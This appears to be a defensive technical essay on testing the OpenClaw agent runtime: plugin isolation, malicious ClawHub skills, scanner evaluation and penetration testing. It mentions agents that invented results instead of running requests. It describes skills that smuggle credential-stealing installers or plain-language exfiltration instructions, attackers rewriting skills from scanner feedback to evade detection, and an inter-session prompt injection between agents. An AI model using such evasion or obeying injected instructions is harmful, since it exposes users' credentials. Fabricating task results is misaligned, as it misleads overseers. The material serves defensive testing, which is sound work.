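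Permission requests can stop an honest plugin from receiving messages by mistake, and tests can catch faults in how they do this. But permission requests can't contain a plugin that ignores them.

There is a reasonable argument for this policy. Plugins add messaging platforms, model providers, memory systems and hooks, all of which work closely with the runtime. Separating them would require a safe way to pass every kind of request between plugin and runtime. Checks inside a shared process would be easy to bypass and could give users false confidence, so it is better to state plainly that a plugin has full access.

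The objection is that the policy advises operators to install only plugins they trust, while ClawHub lets them install a stranger's code with one command. Few users can review that code, and a trustworthy plugin can become malicious if its author sells it or has a password stolen. The policy recommends listing trusted plugins in the `plugins.allow` setting. Because this setting lists plugin IDs, it can block an unlisted plugin but doesn't by itself detect changes to a listed one.

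The risk also grows with the number of plugins. If each of 20 plugins had a 1% chance of turning hostile during a year, independently of the others, the chance of having at least one hostile plugin would be

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%.

The 1% is only an illustration, but in a shared process one hostile plugin is enough to expose the credentials of all the others.

The policy accurately describes the code but is a poor fit for a public registry. It does little harm to an operator who writes all her own plugins. Everyone else has to either rely on reviews, scanners and the tests in the first three rows of the table before loading a plugin, or run it somewhere else.

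### Separate processes and WebAssembly

A runtime can start each plugin as a separate program and exchange messages with it. The runtime can then check every request, and the plugin can't directly change the runtime's memory. But the plugin, like a local MCP server, can still access any file its user account can.

OpenClaw's *Docker test runners* describes one test that starts a real MCP server and checks that the runtime allows and denies the right tools, and another that checks that server processes end after scheduled jobs. Both would be easy to turn into hostile tests. The server could accept and record any call to a denied tool, or ignore a graceful shutdown request.

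WebAssembly, a program format, offers a tighter boundary. A WebAssembly module runs inside a host program and can use only its own memory and the functions the host gives it. The runtime could give a log-reading plugin a function that returns last night's build log, but no function for opening network connections. The plugin would then have no direct way to send the log anywhere.

The disadvantage is that developers would have to rewrite or recompile many existing plugins, and some depend on libraries that need normal access to the operating system. The functions the host provides also become the place to look for flaws. If one of them accepts any file path, a plugin can read Alice's key through it as easily as in a shared process. A tester should call each function with forbidden arguments and watch the canaries.

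NanoClaw, a runtime built on Anthropic's Claude Code, uses containers instead. According to Docker, it routes each message to an agent in an isolated container, and Docker Sandboxes adds a microVM around the container. This confines the whole agent, not each plugin, so a hostile plugin could still read whatever its agent can read, including credentials that another plugin brought into the same container.

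The "calls at run time" test therefore needs different canaries for NanoClaw. A plugin should not be able to reach a fake key on the host or one belonging to an agent in another container, but it could probably read a key inside its own container. Network limits also need a test, because the API-key leak in Docker Sandboxes didn't require a sandbox escape.

### Kitchen Sink and conformance testing

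A conformance test checks that the runtime and a plugin follow the documented interface. Kitchen Sink is a plugin built for such tests. According to OpenClaw's description, it covers commands, tools, messaging channels, memory, image generation and many other features, all with fixed results and no real credentials. For example, a prompt containing "timeout" makes its image generator fail predictably. The plugin should not call outside services, read secrets or start processes.

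Kitchen Sink has three modes:

- "Full" loads the working features together with deliberately invalid registrations.
- "Conformance" loads only the valid features, so that OpenClaw can check for a clean installation.
- "Adversarial" loads only the invalid registrations, so that OpenClaw can check its error messages.

The name of the last mode is misleading, because a plugin that registers a feature incorrectly is broken, not malicious. A pass in this mode shows that the runtime reports mistakes properly, but it is little evidence of how the runtime handles an attacker who registers everything correctly.

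Most of OpenClaw's published plugin tests are conformance tests. One script installs a demonstration plugin and checks that its command, service and other features appear in the runtime's own list. *OpenClaw Pre-Release Plugin Testing*, a set of release-testing instructions reposted on skills.sh, sets goals such as installation, configuration and compatibility. A test with a malicious plugin can't rely on the runtime's list in the same way, because a plugin running in the same process might be able to change it.

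The same feature usually needs both kinds of test:

| Feature | Conformance test | Hostile test |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved commands | A plugin registers `stop` and gets an error | It tries capitals, spaces and similar-looking letters, and `/stop` must still stop the agent |
| Start file | A normal plugin loads without a warning | A plugin names a file outside its folder, and that file must not run |
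| Blocking a tool call | A plugin blocks the call, and the tool does not run | Another plugin tries to undo the block, and the tool must still not run |

The first row reflects a real rule in OpenClaw. A copy of its source code on Hugging Face lists command names that plugins cannot override, among them `stop`, `restart` and `config`. The last row makes sense as a security test only if the plugins run separately, because OpenClaw does not guarantee any limits on what one native plugin can do to another.

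Conformance tests can still catch security flaws. GitLab's list includes a non-malicious plugin for the Nostr messaging network whose endpoints accepted requests without Gateway authentication, so a stranger could change the user's profile. A harmless test plugin with its own endpoint would let a tester check that the Gateway refuses unauthenticated requests. OpenClaw's *Docker test suites* describes a Kitchen Sink test that covers authentication boundaries and resource limits, and another test that checks installation and the rejection of unsupported versions.

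OpenClaw has since removed Kitchen Sink from the registry's listings and no longer uses it as a live test target. Developers can still test with a local copy, but it will gradually stop matching the plugin interface if nobody updates it. An automatic job prevented this in Kitchen Sink by checking for new OpenClaw versions every ten minutes and regenerating the fixture when it found one.

### The plugin-binding release test

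OpenClaw's *Package Acceptance* lists a test named plugin-binding-command-escape among those run on the packaged release candidate. It doesn't describe the test, so readers have to infer its purpose from related documents.

A plugin can bind a conversation so that new messages go to the plugin instead of OpenClaw's usual agent. OpenClaw's *Plugins*, a code change that made this routing more robust, includes tests for what happens when the plugin doesn't answer. If the plugin is missing, the message goes to OpenClaw, and the user sees a notice that can include the command for ending the binding. If the plugin declines the message or fails, the user sees a notice and the usual agent doesn't handle the message. The tests also check that the reply doesn't include the text of an internal error. They use stand-ins for the plugin system, so no real plugin runs.

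OpenClaw's *Slash commands* describes a related kind of binding, in which a conversation belongs to an external agent. Ordinary text goes to that agent, but commands such as `/status` and `/unfocus` stay with the Gateway. "Command escape" therefore probably means that a user's commands can still bypass the plugin, which is desirable, rather than that a plugin can break out of a sandbox. This reading could be wrong, so the code should be read before "command escape" is counted as a sandbox-escape test.

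If that reading is right, the test protects the user's ability to stop the agent, which matters a great deal when a plugin is hostile. Suppose a plugin holds Alice's conversation and answers every message itself. She types `/stop`, and the plugin replies "Stopped" while the agent keeps working.

A hostile fixture could imitate this by claiming and logging every message it receives. The tester would start a long task, then send the stop command, the command that ends the binding, and an ordinary message, in that order. The runtime passes only if the task has actually ended and neither the commands nor the ordinary message appear in the fixture's log. OpenClaw could reasonably guarantee this for a plugin that is merely faulty or claims too many messages. To guarantee it for a plugin that attacks the Gateway directly, OpenClaw would have to run that plugin outside the Gateway's process.

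## Plugin and skill scanners, and how to measure what they miss

A scanner checks whether a plugin or skill is malicious before somebody publishes or installs it. In experiments from 2026, scanners detected between 0% and 98% of malicious skills. The scanner that reached 98% also flagged 90% of the harmless skills, so a detection rate means little without the false-positive rate. Nearly all of this evidence concerns skills, and much less is known about scanners for native plugins.

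### The malicious skills of early 2026

In early February 2026, the security company Koi (2026) audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones. It attributed 335 to a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. The skills looked like tools for tracking cryptocurrency wallets or summarising YouTube videos, but a "Prerequisites" section contained instructions to install another program first. On Windows, this was a password-protected archive, which antivirus software could not open. On macOS, it was a script to paste into the terminal, and the script downloaded a program that steals passwords and wallets. The fake Yahoo Finance helper described earlier used the same trick, and Koi's list contains more than twenty skills with that name.

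The malware was on other websites, so the skill package often contained little except text and a link. But two skills hid a backdoor around line 180 of a working search tool, where it ran during normal searches. Another posed as a weather tool and sent the agent's stored credentials to a web address.

By 16 February, Koi had counted 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700. Other estimates of the malicious share vary widely. Unit 42 cites a Bitdefender figure of about 17% for the first few weeks, while VentureBeat reports that Snyk confirmed 76 malicious payloads in 3,984 skills, or just under 2%. The companies examined different sets of skills and probably did not all define "malicious" the same way.

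On 7 February, OpenClaw announced that VirusTotal, a Google-owned service that runs many antivirus engines, would scan every skill on ClawHub. ClawHub looked up each package's hash, a short fingerprint of its contents, and uploaded the package if VirusTotal had not analysed it before. A language model then read the instructions and scripts. ClawHub approved skills with a "benign" verdict automatically, put a warning on suspicious ones and blocked downloads of malicious ones. It also rescanned all active skills daily. OpenClaw warned that hostile instructions in natural language would not trigger a virus signature.

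### Evidence available to each kind of scanner

| Method | What it examines | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures | Hashes, byte patterns and known malicious addresses | New malware, encrypted archives and plain-language instructions |
| Code rules | Suspicious commands and data flows in the files | Commands that the agent composes later |
| Language model as judge | The meaning of the whole package, compared with its stated purpose | Harm that depends on the user's files, and text written to mislead the judge |
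| Execution in an instrumented sandbox | Tool calls, file access, processes and network traffic | Behaviour that the test does not trigger |

Signatures rarely produce false alarms, but they are easy to evade. Changing one character of a file changes its hash, and a pattern for known malware won't match a new program. Code rules are more general and work much like the static checks a project runs on its own code.

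Plain-language instructions can evade both methods. *Runtime Skill Audit* (Lan and Xiao, 2026) describes a skill that organises files and includes an instruction to select `.json` files and send them for review. The instruction doesn't need to contain a shell command, a web address or the word "password". But on a machine where `auth.json` holds login details, the agent would find that file and send it out with its ordinary tools. As in Khan's test of Cline's workflow, a code-scanning rule would miss the harmful command because the agent writes it at run time.

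A model judge can check whether sending files away has anything to do with organising them. It may still classify a review step as normal, and the attacker can add a plausible explanation. A sandbox can record the agent reading and sending `auth.json` if the tester has planted a fake copy and asked the agent to organise that folder. A short test may miss this if the skill waits for a certain date or a particular word in the request.

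Scanners also miss files that they don't treat as code. VentureBeat reports that three major skill scanners did not check bundled test files for executable code, although a developer's tools may run those files automatically.

### Scanning without running the skill

*AgentTrap* (Zhuang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested scanners on 91 malicious tasks and 50 harmless ones. Each task combined an ordinary user request with an installed skill. Ten of the malicious tasks used widely downloaded but unsafe skills from ClawHub. For the other 81, the researchers added an attack to a popular harmless skill. They replaced real targets with fake credentials and inactive addresses. Every scanner judged the same package without running it.

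| Scanner | Malicious tasks flagged (of 91) | Harmless tasks flagged (of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 0 | 0 |
| Cisco, static rules | 26 | 5 |
| MalBench, static rules | 31 | 7 |
| MalBench with a model judge | 44 | 3 |
| SkillScan with a model judge | 50 | 4 |
| The researchers' own model judge | 80 | 2 |

The best third-party scanner flagged 50 of the 91, even though it included a language model. The researchers' own judge did much better, but they wrote its prompt using expert analysis of plausible skill attacks and also wrote most of the attacks it was tested on. Its result shows that the files contained enough evidence to find most of these attacks, but it doesn't show that the judge would do as well on attacks written by other people.

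The test put VirusTotal at a disadvantage because signatures depend on known files and addresses, and the constructed attacks used neither. The ClawHavoc skills delivered a known family of malware, which antivirus engines are more likely to recognise. The zero result also covers only the antivirus engines, whereas ClawHub's February scheme relied on VirusTotal's language model as well.

Skills that pass a scanner can still do damage. When Zhuang and colleagues gave eight models the malicious tasks with a minimal set of tools, each model carried out between 17 and 75 of the 91 attacks.

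### Running the skill

Lan and Xiao's Runtime Skill Audit tests each skill in four steps:

1. A model reads the skill and lists the tools and sensitive data that it might use.
2. The system writes an ordinary user request that should reach the risky parts, and prepares suitable files and fake credentials.
3. OpenClaw carries out the request in an isolated environment, which records tool calls, file access and network requests. If the run fails because of a missing file, a repair step fixes the setup and tries again, so that a crash doesn't pass for good behaviour.
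4. Another model reads the record and decides whether the skill is harmful, even if the agent refused to carry out the attack.

The system detected 88% of 50 malicious skills and flagged 8% of 50 benign ones, for an accuracy of 90%. The best static baseline, SkillScanner, had a reported accuracy of 77%. That figure seems slightly wrong, since its reported detection rate of 70% and false-alarm rate of 12% give 79%. The scanner mentioned above that had 98% detection and 90% false alarms was SkillScanner with a model judge.

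With only 50 skills in each group, the results are imprecise. The 95% confidence intervals are about 76% to 94% for detection and about 3% to 19% for false alarms.

It is also unclear how much the execution itself contributed. In the paper's worked example, a report-writing skill contained a script that would send the agent's login file to a remote server. The agent read the script, noticed the problem and refused to run it, so the sandbox recorded no network request. The decisive evidence came from reading the code, which a good static judge could also have done.

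A second test measured how well scanners detect malicious skills that an attacker has rewritten to avoid detection. Lan and Xiao started with 20 malicious skills and had a model produce four variants of each, for example by moving suspicious instructions into other files. Static detectors scored the variants, and the one that avoided them best became the starting point for the next round. SkillScanner went from detecting all 20 skills to none after one round, and the static scanner Aguara fell to none after two. Runtime Skill Audit still detected 19 or 20 in every round.

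That comparison favors Runtime Skill Audit, because the attacker selected variants that fooled the static scanner and never tried to fool the runtime test. The results show that static detection can collapse quickly when an attacker targets it, and that evading these static scanners was not enough to evade the runtime test. They don't show how the runtime test would perform against an attacker who was trying to evade it.

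*The Devil Wears Markdown*, the November study by Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026), gives better evidence on what execution adds. They collected 700 skills, used 560 to develop their system and set thresholds, and kept 140 for the final test. In one comparison, they gave the same reasoning system different evidence about each skill.

| System | Malicious skills detected (of 80) | Benign skills flagged (of 60) |
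|---|---|---|
| OSS-Detect-Backdoor | 26 | 17 |
| YARA signatures | 73 | 49 |
| Cisco scanner | 73 | 33 |
| Cisco scanner with a model judge | 68 | 40 |
| Reasoning system, skill files only | 54 | 21 |
| The same, with static findings | 28 | 3 |
| The same, with sandbox evidence | 63 | 5 |
| The same, with both | 68 | 5 |

Sandbox evidence increased detections from 54 to 63 and reduced false alarms from 21 to 5. Static findings alone made the system much less likely to label anything malicious, perhaps because it treated an unremarkable report as evidence of safety.

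Claude Opus 4.8 operated the sandbox, while smaller Qwen models judged the evidence. Opus read each skill, skipped dangerous instructions and recorded why, so some of the improvement may come from a stronger model's opinion of the skill rather than from running it. Giving the judges Opus's comments on the files without running anything would separate the two effects.

A false alarm from this study also shows how hard it can be to tell a harmless skill from malware. A harmless skill named research-lookup used an API key and told users to install a vendor's tool by downloading a script and running it immediately. Its sandbox score was 27.5, below the threshold of 35, and one finding listed the installation command as benign. The system's final verdict was still malware, with a score of 92.

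Cisco's scanner flagged 29% of the malicious tasks in AgentTrap and 91% of the malicious skills in the November study, with false alarm rates of 10% and 55%. The settings may have differed, and Truong-Le and colleagues counted a single alert as a malicious verdict. Whatever the reason, a scanner's detection rate on one set of skills is a poor predictor of its rate on another.

### Skills that recommend a hostile package

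A hostile skill can also do damage through the code an agent writes. In *Trust Me, Import This*, Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2026) made skills that lead a coding agent to use a package the attacker chose. For example, when a user asks for code to download a web page, the agent imports the attacker's package instead of a well-known one. The skill can look like normal advice on company standards.

The researchers gave five such skills to several scanners. None of three static tools classified any as malicious, although one reported a low risk. One of four model-based auditors flagged all five skills, and the other three flagged none. SandyClaw, a commercial product that runs skills in a sandbox, flagged all five. However, SandyClaw also includes a language model. The comparison contained no harmless skills, so it provides no false-alarm rate.

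Liu and colleagues then rewrote the attack for one model using the reasons the scanners gave. The model-based auditor that had detected the original attack no longer reported a problem. SandyClaw's verdict dropped from malicious to suspicious, and its result for the run itself was benign. The rewrite also reduced the share of programs that used the hostile package from about 90% to 66%, which would still make the attack very successful.

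### False alarms when most skills are harmless

In these experiments about half or more of the skills were malicious. A registry will usually have a much smaller share, so false alarms can outnumber correct warnings, as in the earlier example of AI code review. If π is the malicious share, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the chance that a flagged skill is malicious is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

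If 1% of 10,000 submitted skills are malicious, a scanner with Runtime Skill Audit's 88% detection rate and 8% false-alarm rate would flag 88 of the 100 malicious skills and miss 12. It would also flag 792 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so only 88 of the 880 flagged skills, or 10%, would be malicious. Given the uncertainty in the false-alarm rate alone, that share could be anywhere from about 4% to 23%.

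The result depends heavily on the share of skills that are malicious. At the 12% that Koi found in early February, about 60% of flagged skills would be malicious. The same scanner can therefore look accurate during a large campaign and then produce mostly false alarms once the registry has removed the campaign's skills.

If 1% of skills are malicious, automatic blocking on this verdict would stop nine honest publishers for every attacker. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for nine in ten blocked skills to be malicious. A match with known malware may meet that standard, so a registry can reasonably block a matching skill immediately. When a model flags a skill as suspicious, the registry should instead put it on hold or add a warning until a person reviews it.

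Human review also takes a lot of time. At ten minutes each, 880 flagged skills take about 147 hours, and a reviewer who approves nine in ten may start approving the rest out of habit. Starting with the skills that have many users or request the most access would help. Reviewers should also check a random sample of the skills that passed, to find what the scanner missed. In this example, they would have to read about 760 passed skills on average to find a malicious one.

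Combining scanners reduces false alarms only if the scanners agree on the malicious skills. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) compared three scanners on 67,453 skills and found that about 82% of flags came from one scanner alone. All three flagged the same skill in only 468 cases. Requiring agreement would leave few skills to review, but it could discard a correct warning from the only scanner suited to a particular attack.

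Publishers need a way to appeal because most flagged skills are harmless. ClawHub's February scheme let them ask for a review by email. A detailed explanation of why a skill was flagged helps an honest publisher fix or justify it, but Liu and colleagues used such explanations to evade the scanners. A registry could show the publisher which file and requested access caused concern but keep the exact rules and scores private. A person could then decide the appeal, since sending the revised skill back to the same scanner would give an attacker another chance to evade it.

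### How ClawHub scans skills now

OpenClaw's *Security Audits* lists three parts of the current audit: NVIDIA's SkillSpector, Tencent's A.I.G and a risk analysis by ClawHub's own system, ClawScan. An earlier version of *Security Audits* also listed VirusTotal, but only as a supporting signal.

The risk analysis mainly checks whether a skill's contents and requested access match its stated purpose. In March, a model judge rated one skill suspicious because it advertised VirusTotal scanning and asked for an API key, but its code only ran local checks and exempted itself from them, according to ClawHub's *Claw Secure Auditor* (2026). ClawHub's *Skill Review* (2026) rates another skill that used a VirusTotal key as benign because its code did fetch VirusTotal data. A simple rule against reading API keys would have treated the two skills alike.

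ClawHub gives each skill an audit status and a risk level. The status indicates how users should react and ranges from "Pass" through "Review" and "Warn" to "Malicious", with separate labels for unfinished and failed audits. The risk level describes how much power the skill has when it works as intended. A harmless publishing tool may therefore get "Review" and a medium risk level. This system suits the base rates better than a safe-or-unsafe label, if users read the findings.

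Some of ClawHub's safeguards make up for weaknesses in its scanners. A.I.G cannot inspect compiled Python files, so ClawHub rejects skills that contain them before A.I.G runs. The model judge must return a receipt for the files it inspected, tied to their hashes and to a random challenge. ClawHub rejects the result if the record behind it is missing or inconsistent. This catches a judge that gives a verdict without opening the required file, but not one that opens the file and misjudges it.

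According to an audit page on ClawHub, ClawScan does not execute the skill, so ClawHub's own risk analysis lacks the evidence that helped most in the November study. Running every submission would take more computing time, and a sandbox has its own risks, but the registry could run only suspicious or very popular skills.

Warnings are common enough that users may start ignoring them. According to *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026), SkillSpector advises against installing up to 45.8% of the ClawHub skills analysed. ClawHub doesn't treat that advice as its final verdict, but a user who opens the full audit may find it hard to tell which warnings matter.

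### Building a fair test

A test set should separate skills by family, meaning skills from the same campaign or built from the same template. Almost all of the malicious skills in Koi's first audit came from ClawHavoc, so a scanner with one good rule for the fake prerequisite could score 98% on that set and miss every other attack. If a tester splits such a set at random, near-copies end up in both the development and test halves. Truong-Le and colleagues kept exact duplicates together, but copies with a few changed words could still land in both. A better test keeps whole families out of development and reports the detection rate for each family.

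The harmless skills should resemble the malicious ones and include some that need API keys, install other software, send files to a service or discuss attacks in their documentation. Zhuang and colleagues built their harmless tasks from the same kinds of skill as the malicious ones, so their false-alarm rates are more informative than rates on simple text-formatting skills. Somebody must also check the labels. In the November study, 200 of the 300 harmless skills came from a curated list, and the researchers did not review the security of those 200 themselves.

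The test needs many more harmless skills than most studies use. To show with 95% confidence that a scanner's false-alarm rate is below 0.1%, a tester must scan about 3,000 harmless skills and get no false alarms. Accuracy depends on the share of skills that are malicious. If that share is 1%, a scanner that never flags anything is 99% accurate, so the tester should report detection and false alarms separately.

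Each scanner should be tested against an attacker who is trying to evade it. The attacker gets a fixed number of rewrites and sees the same feedback as a publisher would. After each rewrite, the tester runs the skill to confirm that the attack still works, since a skill that has lost its harmful behaviour should not count as a miss. The tester then reports the detection rate before any rewrites, after one, after ten and at later points up to the limit. The early figures matter most if attackers make little effort, but evasion can be quick. Trail of Bits' *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026) reports getting hostile test skills past ClawHub's scanner and several others, with less than an hour's work for three of the four skills.

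The tester must record the exact scanner, rules, prompt and model, and set any threshold before opening the test set. ClawHub's judge used gpt-5-mini in March, but OpenClaw's *ClawScan* (2026) lists gpt-5.5 and a different set of scanners in July, so a detection rate from March is weak evidence about the later system. OpenClaw has published the July configuration so that researchers can repeat its scans. It also checks accepted changes against a dated baseline on part of SkillTrustBench, a public benchmark. Repeated runs are useful even with a fixed model. Truong-Le and colleagues ran each skill in the sandbox only once, so their results don't show how often a second run would have changed the verdict.

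## Penetration tests and what they add before a release

A penetration test is a time-limited, authorised attempt by skilled testers to break a running system within an agreed scope. The testers look for failures that nobody has thought of yet, which most automatic tests don't check for. They also try to combine small flaws into a damaging attack, such as the OpenClaw chain that started with a Gateway address in a tool call and ended with commands running on the host.

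People often use "penetration test" to mean other activities. OpenClaw's old Telegram flaw helps to tell them apart. Its allowlist trusted usernames that could change owner.

| Activity | What it involves | Would it find the Telegram flaw? |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability scan | A tool compares versions and settings with a list of known problems | Only after somebody has published the flaw |
| Source-code audit | Reviewers read the code, usually without attacking an installation | Yes, if a reviewer knows that usernames can change owner |
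| Model red-teaming | Testers try to make the model behave harmfully | Probably not, because the model does nothing wrong |
| Bug bounty | Outsiders search when they like, and the project pays for valid reports | Perhaps, if someone chooses to look at Telegram |
| Penetration test | Testers attack an installation for an agreed period | Yes, if they try taking over an abandoned username |

Red-teaming and penetration testing overlap when the target is an agent. A penetration tester may start with a prompt injection, but the finding is what the runtime then allowed the model to do. OpenClaw had no bug bounty and no money for paid reports, according to its early security policy.

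### Planning a test of an agent runtime

The plan should start with the attacker's position, because an action can be a serious flaw from one position and normal use from another.

| Attacker | Starts with | Might try | What counts as a finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote sender | An ordinary Telegram account | Getting past the allowlist | The agent acts on the message |
| Author of a document | One line in Alice's build log | Steering the agent towards a forbidden tool | The runtime carries out the call |
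| Plugin author | A plugin that Alice installs but has not allowed to load | Writing files outside the plugin's folder | The files appear there |
| Local user | Another account on Alice's server | Connecting to the Gateway as its operator | The Gateway accepts the connection |

A remote sender can also forge a webhook, the request that a messaging platform sends to the runtime when a message arrives. Suwansathit and colleagues count ten OpenClaw advisories for missing or faulty checks on these requests. In the adapter for Twilio, a phone and messaging service, the gap was an option that the documentation called "less secure", so a tester who only looked for departures from the documentation would not have reported it.

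The plan lists the assets to protect, such as private keys, saved credentials and the list of approved commands. Testers should work on a disposable machine with fake credentials and their own messaging accounts. They should not attack Telegram's or the model provider's systems, because those belong to other companies.

Tests on live systems need more precautions. For *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ten professionals and several AI agents attack a university network of about 8,000 computers. The researchers banned destructive actions. While the AI agents worked, one researcher watched and could stop them, and the university's IT staff monitored the network.

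Testers must record the exact package, settings, plugins and model. They should test both the default settings, which many operators never change, and a hardened installation. Based on CertiK's *OpenClaw security report*, the hardened installation could run under a separate unprivileged account, with sandboxing, strict tool policies and allowlists on every channel.

Each finding needs steps that others can repeat, and evidence from outside the agent, such as a fake key that reached the tester's server. If the attack depends on a live model, the report should give the number of attempts and successes. It should also include the harmful tool call, so developers can replay it without the model.

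Testers and developers should agree on severity rules before testing starts. Lin and colleagues gave critical flaws 8 points, high 5, medium 3, low 2 and informational 1, then added points for technical difficulty. The tester with the highest severity score, 64, came fourth overall because the flaws they found were fairly simple. That scoring suits a study of skill, but a release gate should ignore difficulty or give simpler attacks more points, since more people can carry them out.

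Finally, the contract should reserve time for a retest, in which the testers repeat the attack on the repaired version and try variations.

### One finding, from report to regression test

OpenClaw agents can send messages to each other's sessions. Model providers generally expect a conversation to alternate between a user and an assistant, so OpenClaw saved messages from other agents as user messages. According to Suwansathit and colleagues, nothing distinguished them from messages a person had typed.

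Suppose Alice has one agent that reads build logs and another that deploys software. A hostile line in a log could make the first agent send an instruction to the second, which would treat it as Alice's own. A penetration tester's report might read:

- **Position:** author of a document the log agent reads.
- **Condition:** the log agent may send messages to the deployment agent.
- **Steps:** put the instruction in a log, then ask the first agent to summarise the log.
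- **Evidence:** the second session's transcript records the instruction as a user message, and a fake deployment server receives a request.
- **Severity:** high, because control of an agent with few powers gives influence over one with many.

OpenClaw's fix records whether each message came from an outside user, another session or the runtime itself. When the runtime rebuilds the conversation for the model, it puts "[Inter-session message]" before text from another session. The component that saves session memories skips these messages, so a hostile instruction in one doesn't return later as something a user said.

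The retest has to check the label and the model separately, because the runtime should apply the label every time but the model may still obey a labelled instruction. If the attack worked in 12 of 20 attempts before the fix and 3 of 20 afterwards, the fix has helped but the finding is still open. Alice could close it on her own installation by blocking the log agent from sending messages to the other session.

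The part that doesn't need a model can become a permanent regression test.

```
function test_message_origin():
    hostile, typed, forged = three random texts

    send_between_sessions(from = "logs", to = "deploy", text = hostile)
    send_as_alice(to = "deploy", text = typed)

    assert origin_of(hostile) == "inter_session"
    assert "[Inter-session message]" comes before hostile in rebuilt_context("deploy")

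    save_memory("deploy")
    assert typed is in memory           # positive control
    assert hostile is not in memory

    # an outside message with a false but valid label
    send_from_outside(to = "deploy", text = forged, claims = "internal_system")
    assert message was refused or origin_of(forged) == "external_user"
```

The last check covers a weakness in the study's account of the fix. Suwansathit and colleagues write that outsiders cannot forge the origin because the runtime compares it with a fixed list of permitted values. But that comparison only rejects values that are not on the list, so a false value from the list would pass unless the runtime also sets the origin itself.

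The finished test is quick and deterministic, so it can run on every change to the session code. One finding from a yearly penetration test can then protect every later release from the same flaw.

### Published assessments of agent software

*Agents of Chaos*, from February 2026, is a well-known outside assessment of OpenClaw. Twenty researchers attacked six agents for two weeks. In *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*, OpenClaw accepts that the researchers found "ugly failures" but objects to the setup. The agents had disabled guardrails, broad shell access and no sandbox, and were shared by people who didn't trust each other.

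The failures are useful evidence for a company that wants to share an agent among its staff, but they don't show much about whether a security boundary broke, because OpenClaw doesn't promise to separate people who share an agent. The missing sandbox is a weaker defense of OpenClaw, because its sandbox is off by default. A written scope would have prevented much of this disagreement.

In *Before trusting AI security agents, test and govern them*, Ruiz describes another assessment, *Penetration Testing of Agentic AI*. The researchers built a university information system with seven agents and attacked it using methods including prompt injection, database attacks and attempts to run code. They used five models and two agent frameworks. Agents built on AutoGen refused 52.3% of the malicious requests, and those built on CrewAI refused 30.8%.

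The models tested, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old. Refusal is also a poor pass criterion for a penetration test, because it doesn't show whether the system behind the agent would have stopped the attack. In one case the agent wrote and ran the attack code, which failed only because of the test environment. In others the agent invented a result without carrying out the request, so a tester who trusted its answer would have wrongly recorded a successful attack.

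### What outsiders found in OpenClaw after release

The advisories filed against OpenClaw, about half of which concerned the Gateway and incoming messages, came in three waves.

| Period in 2026 | Days | Advisories | Per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January–16 February | 17 | 73 | 4.3 |
| 17–28 February | 12 | 150 | 12.5 |
| 1 March–15 April | 46 | 247 | 5.4 |

Suwansathit and colleagues call the first wave a coordinated audit, but they use the same phrase for a later snapshot of 190 advisories, so it is unclear how much coordination there was. The second wave arrived while developers were still merging fixes for the first.

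These figures show that OpenClaw's checks let many flaws reach users, but not that a penetration test would have stopped most of them. The first wave lasted 17 days, about as long as a long penetration test, and 397 of the 470 advisories came later. Some of those may concern code that didn't exist in February. OpenClaw was also famous by then and attracted far more people looking for flaws than a small project could hire.

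In the university experiment, the ten professionals found 49 different flaws between them, and nobody found more than 13. Most of the flaws were found by only one or two testers, so a clean report from one tester is weak evidence of safety.

Hiring two testers who work separately gives a rough estimate of what remains. If they find a and b flaws, with m in common, the estimated total is

N ≈ a × b / m.

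If one tester finds 12 flaws, another finds 10, and 4 of these are the same, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 4 = 30. Together the testers have found 18, which leaves about 12 undiscovered. The true total is probably higher, because the formula assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find, while both testers tend to find the easy ones.

Outside scrutiny also produces many invalid reports. OpenClaw counted 1,309 reports in total between 10 January and 30 April, of which it had published 535 and closed 746 as invalid. It closed 95 of the 109 reports labelled critical. Some reports complained that plugins execute code, which they are designed to do. OpenClaw made these decisions about its own product, so the numbers partly reflect which security guarantees it chose to make. A penetration test with an agreed scope should waste less of the maintainers' time.

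### Should every release have one?

The reason to run a penetration test before each release is that publishing exposes every user to any remaining flaws at once. Human testers can find flaws that span several components, which file-based test selection tends to miss, and the maintainers can still fix them privately before the release.

The objection is that the result starts to age with the next change. Suppose one change in a thousand introduces a serious flaw that the other checks miss. The chance that 500 changes introduce none is

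0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 61%,

so there is a 39% chance that the tested system has acquired a new one. A busy project can merge 500 changes within weeks. If testers need two weeks for each release, the project must either freeze its code for that long or publish code that they haven't seen. A freeze also delays security fixes.

AWS's *AGENTSEC09-BP03 Implement continuous security validation with automated remediation* makes the objection more strongly, arguing that if an application changes weekly but is tested quarterly, most of it is untested most of the time. That overstates the problem, because most of the code usually stays the same between tests. But a small change can open a new route into old code, so even the unchanged parts aren't entirely safe.

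One approach is to run penetration tests only after major changes. AWS recommends a new test when developers add tools, alter permissions, edit the agent's system prompt or change how several agents work together. The rule about agents working together would have covered messages between sessions, but none of the rules clearly covers a change to how an adapter recognises a sender, which caused thirteen OpenClaw advisories.

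A better trigger for a penetration test is any change, however small, to code that decides whom or what to trust. For each trust boundary, the project could record the last commit that a penetration tester examined. A release manager could then see, for example, that no tester has examined the Gateway login since June, although its code has changed nine times since then. Testers could spend two or three days on that part before the release and examine the whole runtime once or twice a year.

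### Continuous tests by AI agents

The other response is to have AI agents run the penetration tests, so that each release can have one. AWS says its Security Agent finishes in hours, compared with several weeks for a manual test, and provides a repeatable attack and a suggested fix for each finding. AWS sells this product, and its guidance gives no detection rate or false-alarm rate to support the claim.

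Lin and colleagues provide evidence from outside AWS. They compared the ten professionals with several existing agents and with ARTEMIS, their own system, in which a supervising model directs other agents and a separate component checks their findings. They judged each professional and agent on about ten hours of work.

| Tester | Findings submitted | Share valid | Place out of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
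| Best human | 13 | 100% | 1 |
| ARTEMIS with several models | 11 | 82% | 2 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 7 |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 11 |
| CyAgent with Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 57% | 14 |
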